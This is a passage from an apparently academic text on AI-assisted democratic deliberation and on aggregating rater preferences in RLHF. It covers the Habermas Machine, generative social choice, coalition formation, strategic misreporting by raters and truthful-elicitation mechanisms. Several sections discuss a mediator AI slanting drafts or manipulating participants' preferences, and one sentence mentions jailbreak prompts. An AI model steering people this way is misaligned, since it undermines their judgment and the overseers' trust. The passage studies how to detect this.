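Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the best-known system of this kind. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever addressing one another. The exchange takes about 15 minutes:

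1. Each person writes a private opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model writes 16 statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the 16.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
5. People rank the four themselves, and the same rule selects the group's statement.
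6. Each person writes a private critique of that statement.
7. The models use the critiques to produce revised statements, which people rank again.
8. Everyone chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and made one member of each group a mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing the statement the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

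In the main experiments, which had 1,692 participants, people chose the statement revised after their critiques over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a text merely because they had worked on it, so the researchers asked another 245 people to rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had used their critiques. They ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

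Groups also became less divided. The margin between the percentages of members on each side of a question grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. The margin didn't change in a control experiment in which 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. In a statistical comparison of the texts, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. Critiques therefore seem to pull the text toward the people who object, so someone who knows this could have a reason to exaggerate their objections.

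The same team repeated the exercise with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, over three weekly sessions and nine questions, and found similar approval and a similar fall in division. All these groups were small, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that optimizing for endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining the tables in clusters of ten, then combining the clusters.

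This would let people inspect each stage, but it could also amplify a minority's influence. If six votes out of ten decided every stage, a position with 216 well-placed supporters among the 1,000 could win. A faster mediator also doesn't reduce the reading and writing that each participant has to do, which is why *Habermolt* (2026) hands the deliberation to proxies.

### Protecting minorities from the voting rule

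Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the Schulze method because it can let a slight majority override everyone else. If the model writes 99 neutral statements that everybody regards as interchangeable and one that insults a minority, the insulting statement wins if a bare majority prefers it. The influence that Tessler and colleagues measured for minorities was an average, so it doesn't guarantee influence for any particular group.

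Chooi and colleagues would instead give every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block a draft if all its members prefer a large enough share of the possible drafts to it:

share of drafts they prefer > 1 − (group's share of the people) + ε.

Here ε is a margin of error. If it is zero, the clinic, as one of three institutions, can block any draft that it ranks below more than two-thirds of the alternatives. In the example with the insult, any group with 2% of the people can block the insult, because they prefer 99% of the drafts to it and the threshold is only more than 98%.

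Some draft always survives if ε is above zero. If each of the n people in turn strikes out their least favourite drafts, up to a share (1 − ε) ÷ n of all possible drafts, a share ε remains, and no group can block any draft in it. The center can find such a draft by sampling, but the number of drafts and questions it needs grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many. Chooi and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

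The rule doesn't ensure that the clinic prefers the result to the present policy. The result also depends on which drafts the model tends to write. If most of them suit the hospital, the clinic will use up its veto on the ones it likes least. Whoever chooses the model therefore has some of the same power as whoever sets the surplus shares.

### Several statements instead of one

If people disagree deeply, a single statement may hide more than it tells. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, ask for a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion in proportion. Their procedure asks a language model two kinds of question:

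- A *discriminative query* asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
- A *generative query* takes a set of people and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible.

Suppose five statements are to represent 100 patients, 20 patients each. The center asks for the statement that would most please its 20 strongest supporters, judged by the least satisfied of the 20. It adds the statement to the list, sets those 20 patients aside, and repeats the process with the other 80.

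The result satisfies *balanced justified representation*, which means that no 20 people could all rate some other statement at a level θ or higher while each rates their assigned statement below θ. Suppose there were such a group. Just before the center first set one of its members aside, the whole group was still available, so the generative query could have found a statement that 20 people rated at θ or higher. The statement it chose must have done at least as well, so the member set aside with it also rated it at θ or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

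This proof assumes perfect answers from the model and no limit on how many people it can consider at once. If a generative query can cover only an eighth of the population, any procedure that guarantees representation may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the population. Fish and colleagues think real opinions are too regular for this worst case to arise. They proved that if there is a limit on how intricately opinions can vary, random samples are enough, and the sample size doesn't depend on the population size.

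In a trial on abortion policy, 100 US residents answered a survey, and the procedure condensed their answers into five statements. GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers then showed the statements to 100 new people and assigned one to each person. Of these people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

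The second *Generative Social Choice* paper (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit and allowed for errors. Let β be the largest error in a predicted rating, δ the largest shortfall in how much people like a generated statement, γ the fraction of possible supporters the generator attracts, and μ the fraction of the word limit it uses fully. The guarantee then covers only groups that are at least 1 ÷ (γ × μ) times the usual size and whose members would all gain more than 2β + δ.

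With β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, a group would need 28 members instead of 20, and each would have to be more than two points worse off than necessary. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no procedure can improve on 2β + δ in the worst case. Since β is the largest error, an average error of 0.93 implies a weaker guarantee than the one in this example.

Tests of the method used three sets of 80 drug reviews and 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The method scored 3.39 to 3.87 on a six-point scale, while four simpler methods scored 2.54 to 3.28. GPT-4o produced both the statements and the scores, though with different prompts, so we can't tell from the comparison how the reviewers and residents would have rated the lists.

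A list of statements describes opinion but does not settle policy. If three of the five statements favour giving full dosing information and two oppose it, the three institutions still have to choose one rule for their chatbot.

### Coalitions and documents that keep changing

Another way to reach a single text is to let support build up around compromises. *United for Change* (2020) models each person's ideal text as a point in space and assumes that people support any proposal closer to their ideal than the current policy is. Each person starts as a coalition of one. When someone proposes a compromise to two coalitions, the members who support it form a new coalition, provided it is larger than either of the old ones.

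Suppose the policy is now at 5 on the ten-point scale of strictness, and the clinic, care home and hospital would most like 4, 6 and 9. The midpoint between the care home and the hospital is 7.5, but the care home prefers 5 to that. Both would prefer 6.5 to the current policy. Together they have a majority for 6.5, which leaves the clinic worse off than at 5.

The process always ends. Each move raises the first number that changes in the list of coalition sizes, ordered from largest to smallest, and there are only finitely many such lists. When distances behave as they do in ordinary space, the process also finds a proposal with the largest possible support. However, it may take a very long time. *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* (2022) gives cases in which the number of moves grows at least in proportion to 2^(√n/2), where n is the number of people. For 10,000 people, 2^(√n/2)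 is about a million billion.

Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, added a language model that writes the compromises. They also let people join smaller coalitions or vote unpredictably, and ended the process as soon as a coalition had a majority. In simulations about global warming, GPT-3.5 wrote ten sentences for each pair of coalitions, and the mediator proposed the one closest in meaning to a weighted average of their positions. The process took 4.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.5 when GPT-3.5 wrote a single sentence.

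Proposing random sentences took about 42 rounds. Random sentences could win a majority at all, which suggests that the simulated participants were easy to please. They approved texts using a numerical measure of similarity, which can rate "give the maximum dose" as close to "do not give the maximum dose". Even so, some runs had not converged after 10,000 rounds when participants voted predictably and could leave a coalition only if enough of its members approved.

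A constitution may never have a final round, because people can keep proposing paragraphs and changing their votes. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing*, Finanser and Talmon (2025) measure a person's satisfaction as the share of their votes that the document follows. A majority vote maximizes total satisfaction if each person's influence is spread over all the paragraphs they vote on. But this rule never settles, since people can always withdraw their votes and start again. Finanser and Talmon conclude that no rule can both maximize total satisfaction and be guaranteed to settle.

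Their compromise is to make inclusion harder over time. If a fraction x of the votes on a paragraph are favourable, its score after t votes and withdrawals on the whole document is

x × e^(−α × t × (1 − x)),

and it stays in the document if the score is at least 0.5. With α = 0.1, a paragraph with 60% approval fails after 16 votes. By then the requirement is about 75%, and after 100 votes it is about 94%. In simulations with 20 to 40 artificial participants, rules like this made the document more stable but less satisfying. One person could also raise the bar for everybody by repeatedly casting and withdrawing a vote.

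### What is left of the planning theorems

In the MDP procedure, marginal values tell the center which way to move, everyone's utility rises, and the rounds stop only when Samuelson's condition holds. The procedures for texts have weaker counterparts:

| Procedure | In place of a marginal value | What rises each round | What stopping means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Rankings and critiques | Approval, usually but not always | The planned rounds are over |
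| Generative social choice | Predicted ratings | The number of people with a statement | Every large, like-minded group has some representation |
| *United for Change* | Support for a draft over the current policy | The ordered list of coalition sizes | No allowed compromise can form a larger coalition |
| Briman and colleagues | The same, with some chance | Nothing for certain | A majority supports the text |
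| Finanser and Talmon | Votes on paragraphs | The approval that a paragraph needs | Few changes can still pass |

None of these stopping points ensures that everyone prefers the result to the original policy. A critique is the closest equivalent to a marginal value, since it shows the center which way to revise the draft. But "too strict" has no numerical value, so the center can't add it to another person's "too lenient" or use it to calculate compensation.

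The center could restore part of the MDP guarantee by keeping the previous text on the ballot and replacing it only when nobody objects. No round would then make anyone worse off by their own judgment, but progress would be slow. If each of five people independently preferred a revision 66% of the time, all five would prefer it only about one time in eight.

The center would still learn less from stopping than it does in the MDP procedure. There, when the reports add up to the marginal cost, the center knows that no small change would be an improvement and, under the usual assumptions, that no large one would be either. With texts, it has tested only the drafts that the model wrote. Sampling drafts as Chooi and colleagues propose comes closest to certifying that no better text exists, because it limits how many better alternatives a group could still point to.

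### When the proposal changes the preference

All the convergence proofs assume that people's preferences stay the same from round to round. If a draft changes what the clinic wants, approval can rise because the draft improved or because the clinic's preferences changed, and the center can't tell which from its records.

The difficulty also arises with quantities. Suppose the center attaches a persuasive message to its announcement about the pharmacist, and each institution comes to value every hour €1,000 more than before. The procedure now settles at four hours of checking instead of three. The fourth hour leaves the three institutions together €1,500 a year worse off by their old values, but €1,500 better off by their new ones. Each level satisfies Samuelson's condition under the values that lead to it, so we can't use the condition to decide which values should count. An operator that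 sells the checking would prefer the new values because it would sell more hours.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the more general criticism that people often construct their preferences when a choice arises, from values and reasons that a ranking leaves out. On this view, a center that shows people a draft helps create the preference it then records. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate. Somebody would still have to draft those standards, so the drafter's influence would matter more under their proposal.

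The strength of that influence probably depends on how the center uses it. The center might slant its drafts without saying so, or it might defend a draft openly and answer each person's objections. The open defence could well move people more because it addresses their particular doubts, although they can also tell that the center is trying to persuade them.

An AI system could privately coach each person to clarify their views before the group begins, but Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions that build rapport, such as this coaching, carry an added risk of manipulation. The center could also steer the outcome without changing anyone's views, by choosing which drafts people see.

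AI assistance doesn't have to change people's opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages, and that person could edit or ignore the suggestions. The other person reported a better conversation, and neither person's policy positions changed. The suggestions weren't meant to produce a statement that both would endorse.

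### Telling reflection from steering

Changing minds is also one of the purposes of deliberation. The hospital may learn from the clinic that patients who are refused dosing information look for it on worse websites. If the hospital then wants a more lenient rule, holding it to its first answer would preserve a mistake. A procedure that forbade any change of preference would protect people from manipulation, but it would also prevent them from revising their preferences when they learn something new.

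This defence works better for some procedures than for others. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, which on Habermas's own theory shouldn't aim for consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. The machine's citizens' assembly also left out the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include.

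The assembly's results are therefore hard to interpret. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit didn't change. Many separate groups shifted in the same direction, as they would if the better arguments had persuaded people. But the same model wrote every group's statements, so a slant in the model could have had the same effect.

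Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further toward a position when more of the machine's statements favored it. The estimated effect was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This makes a large effect less likely, but the measure captured only which side a statement took. A statement can also persuade by what it omits or by speaking for the whole group. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that showing people an AI-written consensus may amount to "leading the witness".

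An experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. The center would randomly assign similar groups to mediators that have the same facts and opinions but are told to lean in opposite directions. If final opinions follow the lean, the mediator is steering them. If the groups reach the same opinions anyway, the participants' reasons probably explain most of the result. The mediators should run on models from different companies, since a slant they all share would otherwise go unnoticed.

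Such a test can detect only fairly strong steering. If it compared only final opinions, it would need about 390 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, and about 39,000 to detect a one-point difference. Putting people in groups would raise both numbers, and asking for their opinions beforehand would lower them.

The center can also ask people again a few weeks later, after showing them the best arguments against their new view and explaining how the mediator chose its drafts. If they still hold the new view, it is more likely to be one they would stand by. The center should keep their original answers so that anyone can see how much of the agreement came from changes to the text and how much from changes in people's views.

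Finally, people who took no part in the rounds can judge the result. Fish and colleagues did this by showing their five statements to a new sample. Outsiders may reject a text because they haven't heard the arguments behind it, so the center should give half of them a balanced summary of those arguments. If the summary persuades them, the participants probably learned something. If approval is high only among people who went through the rounds with the mediator, the operator should have to explain why before the text becomes policy.

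## Collecting preferences to train a shared model

Even a text that everyone accepts doesn't settle how a chatbot will answer a question about paracetamol. Developers shape a chatbot's answers largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works much like a planning procedure. In each round, the developer acts as the center and proposes two of the model's answers to the same question, and a person called a *rater* replies by picking the better one. The developer fits a scoring function to these choices, trains the model to score higher, and can then start another round.

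Each choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so a million choices fit into 125 kilobytes. The model may have billions of parameters, so its behaviour on questions that no rater saw depends heavily on how training generalizes from so little preference data.

The scoring function usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*. If a rater's scores for answers a and b are u(a) and u(b), the rater picks a with probability

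1 ÷ (1 + e^(u(b) − u(a))).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an option that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Raters aren't always principals. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own preferences to new cases, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have authority to decide. A rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake if the job is to extend the designers' preferences, but if raters have authority, the center has to resolve the disagreement.

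Some choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's judgment of what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The examples below assume that raters know what they want.

### What the fitted scores aggregate

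Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to a question about paracetamol: a full table of doses, the maximum dose alone, and a refusal. Sixty slightly prefer the table. The other forty find it confusing and strongly prefer the maximum dose. Each rater always picks the answer they value more.

| | Full table | Maximum dose | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of the 60 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Value to each of the 40 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
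| Total value | 680 | 940 | 0 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 80% | 70% | 0% |

The full table wins 60% of its comparisons with the maximum dose and 100% of those with the refusal, an average of 80%. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitted scores rank answers by this average, as the Borda count does, if the developer has unlimited data and draws pairs evenly. Training would therefore favour the full table, although the maximum dose is worth much more in total.

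Now suppose the forty value the table at 9 instead of 2. Every rater makes the same choices as before, but the table is now the better answer, by 960 to 940. No method that uses only these choices can pick the better answer in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that comparisons alone can't always identify the answer with the highest average utility. They also found that the standard method does identify it when, roughly, disagreement behaves like the same kind of random noise for every answer. A group with a special need, such as the forty here, violates that condition.

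The Borda count can also override a majority. If the forty really preferred a refusal to the table, the table's average would fall to 60% and the maximum dose would win with 70%, although sixty raters prefer the table to it. Removing the refusal from the list would put the table back in first place. Maura Rivero (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory and AI*, objects to both effects and proposes *maximal lotteries* instead. A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with the probabilities set so that no other answer would be expected to win more votes than it loses against the lottery's pick. When one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. Here it would pick the table, as the sixty prefer, but it would ignore how strongly the forty feel.

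Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that the developer can at least see where people disagree. They tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, without labeling which was which. The standard scoring function rated the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. Using the low end of each answer's range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But this approach would also lower the score of any answer that divides people, including one that a minority badly needs.

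### How a group gains by exaggerating

In the original example, the forty can get their way by pretending to prefer a refusal to the table. The table's average then falls to 60%, and the maximum dose wins. This lie happens to raise the total value from 680 to 940, but if the forty cared only slightly, the same lie would lower it from 960 to 940.

The sixty can retaliate by pretending to prefer a refusal to the maximum dose. The table then wins with 60%, but the refusal comes second with 50%, although everyone thinks it is the worst answer.

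Whether the first lie works depends on which answers the raters see. Stanford's chapter describes a similar result for direct preference optimization, which trains the model on comparisons without a separate scoring function. Under ideal conditions, the more often an answer beats those drawn from the starting model, the more this method favours it. When the starting model gives the table and the maximum dose equally often, the lie succeeds only if that model refuses more than one time in five. A developer who shows raters extra refusals in order to study safety would therefore unintentionally make this lie more effective.

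Comparison data can show how strongly raters feel if they choose less consistently when their preferences are weaker, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Suppose 80 raters prefer an answer without a warning by 0.4 points, and 20 prefer the one with the warning by 10 points. The 80 pick the warning about 40% of the time and the 20 almost always do, so the warning wins 52% of comparisons. If the 80 exaggerate their preference by always rejecting the warning, its share falls to 20%. The 20 can't offset this by exaggerating, because they already pick the warning almost every time.

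*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that if training ignores who gave which answer and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a rater always gains by overstating every preference in the same proportion. A larger overstatement is always better, so no best report exists. A single rater among thousands would gain very little, but an organization that supplies hundreds of raters could gain a lot.

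### The cost of guaranteeing honesty

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about the final model and judge answers by a weighted sum of known features. Its basic example has two raters. Suppose they are the hospital, which values only detail, and the clinic, which values only caution. Answer A contains half a unit of detail and half a unit of caution, and answer B contains three-quarters of a unit of detail and no caution. A is worth ½ to each rater, and B is worth ¾ to the hospital and nothing to the clinic, so A has the higher total.

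If the hospital answers as though it disliked caution as much as it likes detail, A appears worthless to the hospital. The reported totals are then ½ for A and ¾ for B, so training favours B. The hospital gains ¼ and the clinic loses ½.

Preventing such lies altogether can sacrifice much of the total value to raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k raters, no method that always makes honesty each rater's best strategy can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible total value, or 1% with 100 raters. In the simplest case behind the proof, one rater dictates the result. That rater chooses an answer worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, even though another answer is worth almost 1 to everyone. This is a worst case, and a method could do much better on ordinary preferences.

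Their fix restricts the problem to models that can set every feature independently. The developer estimates how much weight each rater gives each feature, takes the median weight for each feature separately, and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Training then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending on whether its median weight is positive or negative. Raters who agree with the sign of the median have nothing to gain by lying, and those who disagree can't change the result by exaggerating.

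Estimates from a limited number of comparisons contain errors, so honesty is only approximately best. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the range of possible models. The stated limit on the loss of average value is roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n).

Because of the second term, if the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the error the same.

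The first term is harder to accept. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, which is true if preferences are spread evenly around the average. It fails when a majority has a mild preference and a minority has a strong opposing one. If 80% of raters give warnings a weight of −1 and 20% give them +10, the average is +1.2, but the median is −1 however many raters there are. The median method would then remove warnings that have positive value across all raters, as the Borda count also can.

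### Paying people for their comparisons

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) still aims to maximize total value, and uses VCG payments to discourage lying. The planner divides a task among people with private costs, for example by asking households to use less electricity when the grid is short of power. Households may not be able to put a price on a colder bedroom, but they can say which of two plans they prefer.

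The planner first chooses a set of informative comparisons and asks each person K of them. It estimates each person's costs from the answers, finds the plan with the lowest estimated total cost, and calculates the VCG payments from the same estimates. Because VCG payments reward honesty, people can profit from lying only if the estimates contain errors.

With high probability, nobody can gain more than ε by lying, and an honest person can't lose more than ε. If everyone is honest, the total cost for N people is at most N × ε above the minimum. Ignoring logarithms, ε is proportional to d/√K, where d is the number of features that determine a person's costs and K is the number of questions, so asking four times as many questions halves ε.

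In a repeated version, the planner alternates between asking questions and using the answers for longer and longer stretches. Over T rounds, the total gain from lying grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the upper limit on the average gain per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds grows eightfold.

Landolt and colleagues simulated households that each answered 1,000 questions, which would take a real household nearly three hours at ten seconds a question. A household that overstated its costs gained at most $0.03 under VCG, compared with up to $0.22 when the planner paid households the costs it had estimated for them.

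Language models would need far more questions. The guarantee requires more than d × (d + 1)/2 comparisons per person, where d is the number of features. That threshold is 210 for 20 features and 500,500 for 1,000. The guarantee also assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features and that the planner knows how much people waver. The planner may also have to cover a deficit.

### Rewarding accuracy

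Some comparisons have a right answer that becomes known later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, use this to keep raters honest without payments. Their main example is a navigation app that asks drivers whether a route is congested and later checks with road sensors. Each driver reports a probability, and the app averages the reports using a weight for each driver. After each check, the rule is

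new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

Suppose a driver believes that the chance of congestion is 60%. Reporting 60% gives an expected squared error of 0.24, while claiming 80% gives 0.28 and claiming 100% gives 0.40, so the driver expects to keep the most weight by reporting honestly. A cruder rule could reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan describe one that gives full weight for an error of up to 0.2, half weight for an error of up to 0.5, and none beyond that. Under this rule, the same driver would expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting 60% and 0.6 for claiming 80%.

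Hao and Duan proved that the app's total squared error over T rounds exceeds that of the single best driver by at most

3 × √(T × ln N ÷ 2),

where N is the number of drivers. With 50 drivers and 10,000 rounds, the excess is at most about 0.04 per round. In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one had more than 90% of the weight after 500 rounds.

This is a good way to learn the maximum dose of paracetamol but a bad way to decide whether a chatbot should state it. Hao and Duan assume that raters want a high weight and don't care what the model does with their answers. If the hospital and clinic disagree about values, no later measurement can show which was right, and giving one of them nearly all the weight would be unfair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods, such as peer prediction, that use payments to encourage honest answers to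 subjective questions when nobody can check them. Even if everyone answered honestly, the developer would still have to decide how to combine the answers.

### Which planning results still apply

Limits that hold for every procedure also hold for RLHF. If the clauses of a policy interact freely, a developer can't guarantee finding the best combination with a few comparisons, and raters who care about the result may have reasons to lie. The MDP procedure's guarantees mostly don't apply to RLHF.

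Convergence is the first difficulty. If every possible answer had its own score, a standard version of the fitting step would have only one solution. In practice, developers fit one neural network and then train another, and neither problem is convex, so small improvements can lead to different results from different starting points, as with the two-peaked dosing policy.

Even successful fitting doesn't guarantee a Pareto optimum. Fitting ends when the scores match how often each answer wins as closely as they can, while Samuelson's condition concerns what a change is worth to everyone together. A setting can satisfy one condition without the other, as the full table did.

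The scores may be less reliable for the revised model's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the revised model may write answers unlike any the raters judged, and that raters' labels can drift over time. The developer can collect new comparisons, but these involve different answers, so they can change the ranking even if nobody's preferences have changed. The developer has to choose when to stop, because no round of comparisons shows that further revision is pointless.

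Raters also never approve the result. In the MDP procedure, the payments ensure that no small step leaves an honest principal worse off. An RLHF rater sees a few hundred pairs of answers, earns a wage that doesn't depend on the outcome, and may never use the finished model. A developer could ask people from each affected group to compare the old and new models before release. If the clinic's patients mostly preferred the old one, the developer would know that training had made them worse off, even if the average score had risen.

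Bachmann and colleagues also propose testing whether taking part ever hurts a group. The developer runs the system with and without that group's stated preferences and counts how often the group would prefer the result without them. This is practical when the system reads people's preferences as it answers. If preferences are built in through training, the developer would have to train an additional model for each group.

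### Other points where preferences enter

Raters can choose only between answers that the model is able to write. Many earlier decisions determine what those are, and Bachmann and colleagues match most of them to a known type of collective choice:

| Decision | What people could report | How to combine the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow a use | Requirements, such as a limit on bias | A vote on which measures to use and medians for the limits |
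| What data to train on | Preferred shares of different kinds of data | Rules for dividing a total proportionally |
| How to label the data | The label that seems right | Voting rules for finding the truth, or a mixture of labels |
| Which architecture to use | Limits on energy use, or a need for explanations | A vote among designs that can do the task |
| Which values to write into a constitution | Values to include | An election with several winners |
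| How to adjust answers after release | Preferred sources and principles | Rules agreed in advance |

Some of these decisions suit a planning procedure better than the model's parameters do. For example, a developer can raise the share of medical texts in the training data from 4% to 5% and then ask again. But people would still need to know how the change affects the chatbot's answers, and finding out could require training a trial model for each proposal. A limit on bias is easier to discuss because people can understand it without knowing how the developer will meet it.

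Technical decisions are the easiest for a developer to keep to itself. Bachmann and colleagues note that a developer can reject public wishes about architecture by appealing to what the task requires. They suggest limiting the vote to designs powerful enough for the task, or letting people veto designs they find unacceptable. But if only the developer can judge which designs are powerful enough, it can keep any design it dislikes off the ballot.
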